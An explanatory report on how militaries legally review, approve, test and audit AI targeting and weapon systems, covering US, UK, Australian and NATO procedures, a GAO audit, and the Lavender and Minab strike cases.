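The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical weapons. If none does, the weapon must still meet general rules. For example, it must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to direct it at a military target. No treaty bans attack drones as such, so the review of this one mostly examines whether it can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

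Whether the drone passes legal review depends on where the army flies it. In the earlier example, only 32% of the detector's alerts were correct in the area with few targets. If the drone attacked on every alert there, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit something other than a target, possibly including civilian cars. A lawyer might therefore reject it for that area, and consider it for areas with more targets only if further limits were added. The law sets no permitted error rate, so the lawyer would have to make a judgement even with perfect test data.

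The Protocol does not say how a state should decide, and the ICRC notes that each state is responsible for its own procedure. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The process adopted by the UK for conducting ‘weapon reviews’* (2016), serving military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews for its central legal service. These lawyers are outside the project team but belong to the armed forces that want the weapon. A compendium by SIPRI (2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, including the United States, which has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. SIPRI also notes an argument that the duty binds every state, including those that have not joined the treaty.

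Outsiders can rarely check these reviews. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that states need not share them, that no international body oversees them and that there are no agreed international standards for conducting them. Some help is available from a guide the ICRC published in 2006 and from DCAF's October 2026 guide to putting Article 36 into practice.

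AI makes this procedure harder. A few hundred firings are a good guide to how the next artillery shell will perform, because the factory makes every shell to the same design. The drone's behaviour depends on its training data and on the conditions it encounters in the field, so the lawyer has to rely on engineers' tests and understand their limits. If the drone also kept learning in service, its behaviour could come to differ from what the lawyer approved, even if nobody decided to change it.

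Software updates raise the question of when a weapon becomes "new". If a full review takes eight weeks and the supplier releases a version every two weeks, the supplier will have released four more versions by the time the lawyers finish. A practical answer is to approve some changes in advance, provided each new version passes a fixed set of tests, and to reopen the review when the army changes the target types, sensors or areas of use. The tests need to cover old abilities as well as new ones, as JSP 936 requires for any updated AI.

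Decision-support systems may escape the review. A state could argue that a system like Lavender is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare because it does not fire anything. The opposing argument is that a system for choosing whom to attack is part of a method of warfare, and that its errors can kill people just as a faulty missile can. Lawyers still debate the scope of the duty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must conduct reviews involving AI and what those reviews must cover. Meanwhile, an army can avoid the argument by having lawyers review any software that contributes to a strike, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

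### The US senior review

In the United States, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from officials well above the programme. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. The attack drone fits that definition, but the original detector does not because it only alerts an analyst.

Senior officials at the US Department of Defense review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, as the department's manufacturing technology programme, DoD ManTech, explained after the directive's 2023 revision. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. None of them runs the weapon's programme, but all work for the department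 that wants the weapon, and the acquisition chief is also responsible for buying weapons.

Reviewers need evidence about the operators as well as the machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires testing of hardware and software, along with training and doctrine that help operators understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. The controls must also be "readily understandable to trained operators". *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, also lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. For the drone, this means testing whether an operator can call off an attack in the seconds available, including when the enemy is jamming the link.

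One exemption in the 2023 version lets operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles skip the senior review if they attack equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. The exemption makes some sense, since a weapon that shoots at incoming drones seldom has to judge whether a person is a civilian. But its software still has to recognise equipment correctly, and a vehicle usually has people in it.

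These rules may already be out of date. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. Trump also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on national security AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, nevertheless told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change, and that a revision of the directive was already coming. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 places accountability in the military chain of command, not with external regulators.

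The revision could also change which systems need approval. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, even though software that assigns targets to many drones can make the decision that matters. The researchers want the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

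This would close one gap, but software that recommends targets to a human would still fall outside the definition, even if the human approved almost every recommendation within seconds. Reviewers could instead test the operators by planting errors among the recommendations in trials and counting how many they catch. If the operators miss most of the planted errors, the system is close to an autonomous weapon in practice.

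### Independent operational testing

The Pentagon's most independent internal check is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the programme manager, whose career may depend on the test results. The military services' own test agencies run the trials, but the director approves the test plans for major programmes. Under US law, a major weapon programme cannot go into full-rate production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

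In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He called some of the office's work redundant, but the director's legal duties did not change. With about half as many people to read test plans and attend trials, the office is likely to rely more on evidence from the service that wants the weapon.

The legal trigger also fits software poorly. Congress wrote the rule for hardware, where a decision to build hundreds of aircraft gives testers a natural point to intervene. An army can copy software to thousands of users without building anything. CSIS notes that the deputy defense secretary made Maven Smart System a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget, only in March 2026, when it already had tens of thousands of users. For a system like this, limiting the number of users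 or the permitted uses before independent testing would probably work better than limiting production.

### The British approval ladder

The UK's JSP 936 covers weapons as well as target recognition, planning tools and language models for personnel work, but not common office tools where the risk is low. Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The officer must make sure every AI project in the organisation has suitable assurance. When AI moves from developers to an operational unit in another organisation, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

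Each organisation's executive board must send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence", to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant. The directive names no auditor, however, so the evidence could go unread unless the under secretary or an outside body asks for it.

Individual projects go through a separate approval process. The team rates the ethical risk of each use case by combining the likelihood and severity of harm, both at the start and again if the project changes materially. The rating determines who must approve the project.

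| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention, as do novel or contentious uses. If the risk is high enough, the project must also go to the ministry's AI policy unit. Even for AI weapons, the approval level depends on the risk rating, so ministers do not automatically see every one.

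The rating is based on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended. This can tempt teams to lower the rating by adding safeguards that may not work. Suppose a team wants to use the vehicle detector to build a strike list. It first rates the risk as severe, then adds a check by an analyst and lowers the rating to moderate, which moves the decision from the under secretary to the team's own organisation. If automation bias leads the analyst to accept nearly every alert, the check changes who approves the use but does little to protect civilians. An auditor should therefore ask for trial evidence on each safeguard before accepting the rating.

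JSP 936 has stricter rules on independence for verification than for ethics. It requires a separate team to verify the system using separate data, which makes it harder for developers to assess their own work. For ethics, it says that large or risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent assurance mechanism. A safety or quality manager may also serve as the ethics manager after showing enough competence and independence.

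The directive sets some firm limits. Teams must not adopt AI if uncertainty about whether they can assure it creates too much risk, and they must stop development or use if severe harm is occurring. If an operational system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, they must take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. But the ministry acknowledged in 2024 that the directive was in many respects an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the added risk, so an auditor may find a project that follows the directive without meeting all of its technical requirements.

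### Australia and NATO

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires every AI capability to have a named Accountable Officer at each stage, from research to decommissioning. The officer, who could be the capability's manager or sponsor, must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next officer before handing over the capability. An officer who delegates work remains accountable.

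This makes it easy to find out who was responsible after an accident, but it is less reassuring before one, because a capability's sponsor has a clear interest in seeing it enter service. The policy requires controls in proportion to the risk, including testing and reviews after incidents, but it has no equivalent of Britain's table for sending riskier projects to higher officials. Under the policy, staff are to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity, and throughout an AI weapon's life, on whether it needs an Article 36 review and at which stages. This suits frequently updated software better than a single review at purchase.

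The Australian policy names bodies outside the department as the source of independent oversight, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. They can inquire and report, but the policy gives none of them a vote on whether to field a system. Inside the department, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre both governs and accelerates the use of AI. The same combination of roles creates a conflict of interest in Washington. The policy does not cover the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency with its own AI framework.

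NATO's role is to help its members agree on what counts as good evidence, while each country decides whether to field a system. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing good practice in managing risk and a certification standard for Responsible AI. NATO's principles, as quoted by the Australian Army's professional website The Cove, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These are too general for an auditor to test without further criteria.

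Under JSP 936, a British senior officer must be satisfied that foreign-made AI meets British policy before using it, and must have a statement of ethical assurance. An ally's certificate could reduce the work this takes if it included test results and described the test conditions, rather than only recording a pass. The officer could then check whether those conditions matched the planned mission instead of starting again.

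### Do the reviews take too long?

Armed forces have good reason to worry about delay, which can lead to deaths. Goussac and Boulanin show how slow traditional procurement can be with the example of the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. On that timetable, an AI model would be obsolete long before it arrived. CSIS adds that waiting is harmful in wartime because Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement.

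The US counter-drone programme shows this pressure. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a spokesperson for the responsible task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) then reported on a memo meant to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones.

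A week after Trump ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

The UK Ministry of Defence argues that reviews can speed up adoption, because commanders and allies hesitate less to use a system they know is reliable and lawful. Goussac and Boulanin similarly argue that, in purchasing, suppliers who know from the start what evidence the army wants can design for it and avoid repeated document requests and expensive changes later.

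Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a comparison of how long reviewed and unreviewed systems took to reach useful service. They are most convincing when mistrust or rework is causing the delay. They are less convincing when a unit under drone attack already trusts the system and needs a software fix by the end of the week, because a review would delay the fix.

How long reviews delay a system depends largely on when lawyers and testers get involved. If they join only at the end, they hold up a finished product, and any serious fault sends it back to the designers. If they agree on the tests at the start, developers can collect much of the evidence as they go. The army can also approve a narrow use first, so it might let an attack drone operate over open desert in daylight, away from roads, while tests in forests and towns continue.

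There is also a good case for lighter review of some counter-drone weapons, since most of their targets have nobody on board. But before fielding one quickly, the army would need to know how often it mistakes a friendly helicopter or civilian aircraft for a drone.

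## How can a system be audited once it is in use?

Once units start using the vehicle detector, auditors can study real decisions as well as test results. Trials rarely include exhausted analysts or an enemy who has learned to hide, so some faults appear only during use. Auditors can trace these faults only if the army kept records at the time.

### What to record

For each decision, auditors have to reconstruct what happened from the camera image to the strike. The table lists what they need, using an invented case in which the detector marks a farm lorry as a military one.

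| Record | Invented example | What it helps auditors find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Detector 4.2 and its settings | Whether the same fault is still in service |
| Inputs | Video frames, plus the date of any map or database entry | Whether the software or its data was wrong |
| Output and confidence | "Military lorry", 0.94 | Whether high scores deserve trust |
| What the operator saw | A red "high" label, with no farm buildings on the map | Whether the operator could have spotted the mistake |
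| Time taken | 11 seconds | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Action | Analyst accepts, named commander approves | Who decided what |
| Result | Later footage shows a load of hay | Whether the recommendation was right |

If a system can rewrite its own program during operation, nobody can be certain afterwards what code was running (Wood and Rebera, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). An army can avoid this by freezing the software for each mission and keeping a copy of every version.

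The army should also check confidence scores against results. Of 100 alerts with a score of about 0.94, about 94 should be correct. If only 70 are, the score is too high, which misleads the people who rely on it. A log of alerts doesn't include the vehicles that the detector missed, so the army should also keep a random sample of footage in which the detector found nothing.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon preserve language models' reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to choose the target. A trace may leave out what produced the answer, so auditors should treat it as a lead and test it. If they suspect that an old database entry led to a recommendation, they can remove the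 entry, run the same model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Testing people and software together

Suppose a team of analysts handled 500 recommendations last month. The auditor asks experts with better images and more time to judge each one, and they find that 450 were right and 50 were wrong.

| Recommendations | Accepted | Rejected | Total | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
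| Right | 440 | 10 | 450 | 98% |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| All | 480 | 20 | 500 | 96% |

The overall acceptance rate of 96% is a poor measure of automation bias, because people should usually accept advice that is usually right. If the software had made only 10 mistakes, a team that accepted 480 recommendations could have caught all of them. A better measure is the share of wrong recommendations the team accepted, which was 80%. Its checks reduced the share of wrong targets only from 10% (50 of 500) to about 8% (40 of 480), and it also rejected ten real targets. The 80% is based on only 50 wrong recommendations, so the team's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

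To find out why the team accepted so many of the software's mistakes, the auditor can give similar analysts the same 50 cases without the software's advice. If they mark only 15 as targets, the advice is swaying people, and a different screen, more training or more time might help. If they mark 38, the analysts probably lack the information to see the mistakes, and training them to be more sceptical will achieve little.

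Timing data can mislead here because people slow down when something already looks odd. Even if the team spent a minute on each mistake it caught and ten seconds on each one it missed, the extra time may not be why it caught them. A better test is to give some analysts a minimum review time and compare their results with those of the other analysts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people who keep deferring to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments alone, so it makes sense to repeat the unaided test every few months.

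### Commanders with ninety seconds

A commander cannot do any of this during an attack. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, describes a hypothetical officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike. An ally's model has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and an allied intelligence team the officer has never met has spent 16 hours studying it. The officer is responsible for the decision under Australian law. According to the article, commanders must answer for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", and published Australian doctrine does not yet explain what standard applies to them.

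The paper suggests procedures that units could try now. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and any warning about the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. A second person would have to agree to any strike above a set level of risk. Every strike that began with an AI recommendation would leave a record of the model, its confidence and the checks people made, and a higher headquarters would study these records together.

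These procedures require few resources and would produce much of the log that an auditor needs. They are less convincing as a check at the moment of decision. The military lawyer in the scenario has thirty seconds to advise, and the proposed legal script has five questions, which leaves six seconds for each. The first is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. This is probably the most useful question, but answering it properly could take hours. Much of the checking therefore has to happen before the scenario's ninety seconds start. According to the article, an officer who finds that nobody has done it can refuse.

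The law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army cannot use time pressure as an excuse for skipping the checks if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method.

### Detecting drift without the right answers

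Drift is a change in a system's performance because the data it processes in use differ from those in training or testing. Weather alone can have a large effect. In 2024, Maven reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Such a system could be much less accurate in January than when a unit tested it in September.

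Drift in a system's accuracy is easy to measure when auditors can quickly compare its outputs with what happened. If software predicts that a pump will fail, a mechanic can open the pump and check. After a strike, it may take months to establish what happened, or nobody may ever visit the site. Auditors then have to combine several weaker methods.

Auditors can start by checking whether the inputs have changed. In the earlier test, the detector found 98% of vehicles in desert but only 68% in forest. If the brigade moves and 60% of the vehicles are now in forest, the expected overall detection rate falls from 95% to 80% (0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68). Auditors can make this estimate without checking any alerts, but it assumes that the detector still performs as it did in each terrain.

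Watching the outputs is less informative. In the area with few targets, the detector produced 293 alerts for every 10,000 objects. If its false-flag rate rose from 2% to 5%, the number of alerts would roughly double, to 590. The number would also double if the share of real targets rose from 1% to about 4%. The army would know that something had changed, but would need other evidence to tell a failing detector from an enemy offensive.

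Experts can provide that evidence by rechecking a random sample against later images or reports from the ground. If they recheck 200 vehicles a month, they would usually notice a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%, but would often miss a fall to 93%.

Some cases stay unresolved, and the army should count them separately. Suppose later evidence shows that, of 100 strikes, 60 hit the right target and 5 hit the wrong one, while the other 35 remain unresolved. The error rate is between 5% and 40%. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives about 8%, but that is a fair estimate only if they resemble the resolved ones. They may well differ, because the places investigators cannot reach are often those where the army had the poorest information.

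### When to review again

Decision-support systems need triggers for a new review, just as weapons do. An article in The Cove recommends that Australia require a review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. Its example is Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven when the US government ended the company's federal contract in February 2026. Switching suppliers can leave the interface unchanged, so operators may keep habits that don't suit the new model.

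An increase in workload should also trigger a new review, even if the software's purpose stays the same. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get a fifth of the attention. Any approval that relied on careful human review would then need to be reconsidered.

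The army should also set limits before deployment, such as a minimum detection rate or a cap on how often operators accept wrong recommendations. If it sets them after seeing the results, a commander who likes the system can argue that a further small decline is tolerable. After a serious incident, the army should suspend the affected function until someone outside the unit has examined it.

### Incidents, near misses and civilian harm

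In the example of 500 recommendations, the ten wrong ones that analysts rejected were near misses. The army can learn from them without anyone having died, but it learns little if the analyst only clicks "reject". A useful report also gives the reason, such as "school bus", and keeps the images. Someone then has to look for patterns across units and tell the developers. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of practices that researchers compiled with 49 specialists, recommends constant feedback of this kind between people who work on a system at different stages of its life.

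Incentives can easily discourage near-miss reporting. A unit that reports fifty errors looks worse than one that reports two, even if the only difference is that it is more careful. Analysts may also fear that admitting a mistake will harm their careers. Separating these reports from discipline would help, except where there is evidence of a crime.

An investigation of civilian harm usually begins with a damaged building, before investigators know whether AI was involved. The first sign may be reports from residents or outside casualty monitors. Investigators then need the time and coordinates of the strike to match it to a targeting record, and that record has to link to the software's log. They also need someone who can run the same model version on the same inputs, and a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

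Investigators should ask whether the software chose the target, but also whether it ranked a target that a person proposed, copied an old error into a new list, or failed to warn of a school nearby. It might also have produced so many targets that nobody checked them properly, which investigators can test by comparing error rates on busy and quiet days.

The United States has cut the staff who might do this work. Its civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war in Iran, reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. One person working full-time would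 need more than six years to spend an hour on each of the 13,000 targets struck in the campaign's first 38 days.

The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), although the count left out strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. A total like this would help an AI auditor only if each case included a note of which software the targeting staff had used.

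### Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge that Lavender exists, which makes its existence the best-documented fact about it. Human Rights Watch studied four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, not all of which involved AI, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

In 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* how people used Lavender. By their account, it nominated tens of thousands of people, and officers spent about 20 seconds on each, often checking only that the target was male. One described himself as a rubber stamp. If this is accurate, officers must have accepted a very high proportion of wrong recommendations, since checking only the target's sex would catch few mistakes.

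The IDF reject this account. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, say their systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and call the magazine's figures "baseless in fact".

The Cove's article argues that any armed force using AI at this scale needs clear procedures, whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700 and whether the error rate was 10% or 1%. That is true, but the difference matters for an audit, because the higher figures would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed and the lower ones 37. Logs of review times and rejected names could settle much of the dispute. Israel has published no known inquiry into Lavender's role in any particular strike, so outsiders have to choose between anonymous testimony and official denial.

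### Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other sources give different death tolls. An analysis on Just Security reported that images of the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this conflict.

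Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). This does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target.

Accounts of what went wrong come mainly from unnamed sources. The *New York Times* reported a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Futurism. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the targeting staff missed the analyst's note because the systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence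 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared these images with older ones. If they did not, human approval was a weak safeguard because the reviewers relied on the same outdated information. CNN's account suggests instead that people dismissed a correct warning from their own software, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. An audit of operators should therefore count the warnings they ignored as well as the mistakes they accepted.

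These explanations can all be partly true, and each would leave traces in a good log.

| Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Outdated database entry | Date when someone last verified the site |
| Missed analyst's note | Where the note was stored and which systems could retrieve it |
| Ignored warnings | Each alert shown, who dismissed it and when |
| Software proposed or promoted the target | Model version, inputs, output and ranking |
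| Too little time to check | Time spent on this target and the number each reviewer handled that day |

The armed forces have said little publicly about the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department was still investigating, and CENTCOM declined to comment, according to a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

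An official inquiry appears to have examined the software. According to the *New York Times* report that Futurism cites, the military was investigating whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that, whatever the inquiry found, "human error" was ultimately the cause. That may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't establish whether the software made the error more likely, which an auditor needs to know to prevent another.

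The Pentagon began a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. Two weeks after the vote, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) assessed the strike's legality from the available evidence. The Pentagon is not known to have published its findings since.

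CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether this helps depends on what information the new checks use. If a reviewer and a program each miss 10% of outdated entries and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those entries will get past both, but they could miss the same 10% if both consult the same old record.

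## What have audits of military AI programmes found?

Investigating an incident like the Minab strike takes logs and error rates, but published audits of military AI contain very few of either. Auditors have mostly examined the organisations that manage AI rather than the systems themselves. An audit of the organisation using the vehicle detector might find that nobody is responsible for monitoring it after deployment, while an audit of the detector itself might find that it misses a third of the vehicles in forest. An army can have either problem without the other, but it is less likely to discover the missed vehicles if nobody monitors the detector.

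### GAO's ten cases

The most detailed public audit is GAO's report of 14 October 2026, which took two years. GAO's staff read documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense, asking each about one AI use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news account, lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

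GAO examined how far each case followed the six "tenets" of Responsible AI, which the deputy defense secretary set out in a May 2021 memo. The tenets build on the department's 2020 ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that a memo is "not a department instruction", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A team that ignores the tenets is therefore not necessarily breaking a binding rule.

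The table gives the main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance of the selected case | All 10 had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements for the selected case | 4 said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
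| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

Almost every component had an oversight body or was creating one, but four of the ten said they had no requirements that matched the tenets. An oversight body can meet regularly without changing what engineers have to build. If no requirement limits how often the vehicle detector may flag a civilian lorry, the detector cannot fail a test for flagging too many. The four "no" answers do not prove that the projects lacked adequate requirements, though, because a project could have a demanding accuracy requirement that its staff don't think of as Responsible AI.

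The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have had a reasonable excuse. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, and someone working on a prototype may not know which unit will run it. But the team has to decide at this stage what the system will record, which determines what anyone can monitor later.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as careful teams should, so their answers don't necessarily mean the projects were unsafe. The other four teams may have been working on harmless office tools or early prototypes, or may not have looked very hard for risks. GAO would need to see their risk assessments, if they had any, to tell which.

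GAO warns that its ten cases cannot represent the whole department. They make up less than 3% of the 378 reported use cases, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four "no" answers would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO instead chose one case from each component, so Cyber Command counts for as much as the Army. The respondents were also describing their own projects, which gave them some reason to answer favourably.

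The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before the department's new AI strategy of January 2026, so its answers cannot show how the strategy changed these projects. GAO did update its case summaries to March 2026.

### The council and the empty posts

GAO's findings about the CDAO's office are firmer because they don't depend on the ten cases. Since May 2021, the Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for staff who work on Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

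Officials from four components said they had problems during this gap that collaboration could have helped with. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, according to Bot Mutiny. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and found it hard to learn how other components had built theirs. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

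A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions in the CDAO's office, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring that followed the office's move under the department's research chief. With 378 use cases, that is one person for every 126. The components are responsible for carrying out the policy, so these three don't have to inspect every case, but they are supposed to help the people who do. Officials in the survey said that better access to expertise, or to staff who knew the guidelines, would help them use AI responsibly.

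The 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools, processes and training. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 as unfinished, which leaves 35, or 55%, complete after almost four years. This is a rough measure of progress because some tasks are much easier than others. According to GAO, one of the first tasks the department finished was having its components name or hire people to lead their Responsible AI work.

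Two complaints in the survey come closest to describing problems with actual systems. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous military uses of AI are likely to run. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Better contracts might solve the second problem, but GAO had already found that the department does not systematically collect lessons about which contract terms work.

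GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, although that was only eight days after publication. The department has had longer to act on an earlier GAO report on the AI workforce, which asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workers. The department partially agreed and planned to finish coding the relevant jobs by September 2026, but by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations about AI staff and collaboration.

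Recommendations sometimes work. After an earlier audit, the department set up an annual check on whether its AI strategy needed revising, and GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation. But a central office can write such a procedure by itself, as it can a council charter. Neither of the 2026 recommendations requires anyone to change or retest a particular system, so the department could carry out both and the three officials might still not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

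### Responsible AI after January 2026

The tenets in GAO's survey date from 2021, and the department has since changed its priorities. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In this memorandum, Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

The 2022 plan was already meant to speed up adoption by building trust. Hegseth wants to speed it up mainly by removing obstacles, and the memorandum includes "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials should eliminate them.

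| | Guidance of 2020–2022 | Strategy of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI spreads faster | Testing builds trust | Competition, fast updates and fewer obstacles |
| What "Responsible AI" emphasises | Ethical principles, oversight, verification, monitoring | Objective models, free from supplier limits on lawful military use |
| How officials measure progress | 64 lines of effort | Speed of deployment, length of operational cycles, usage and effect on missions |

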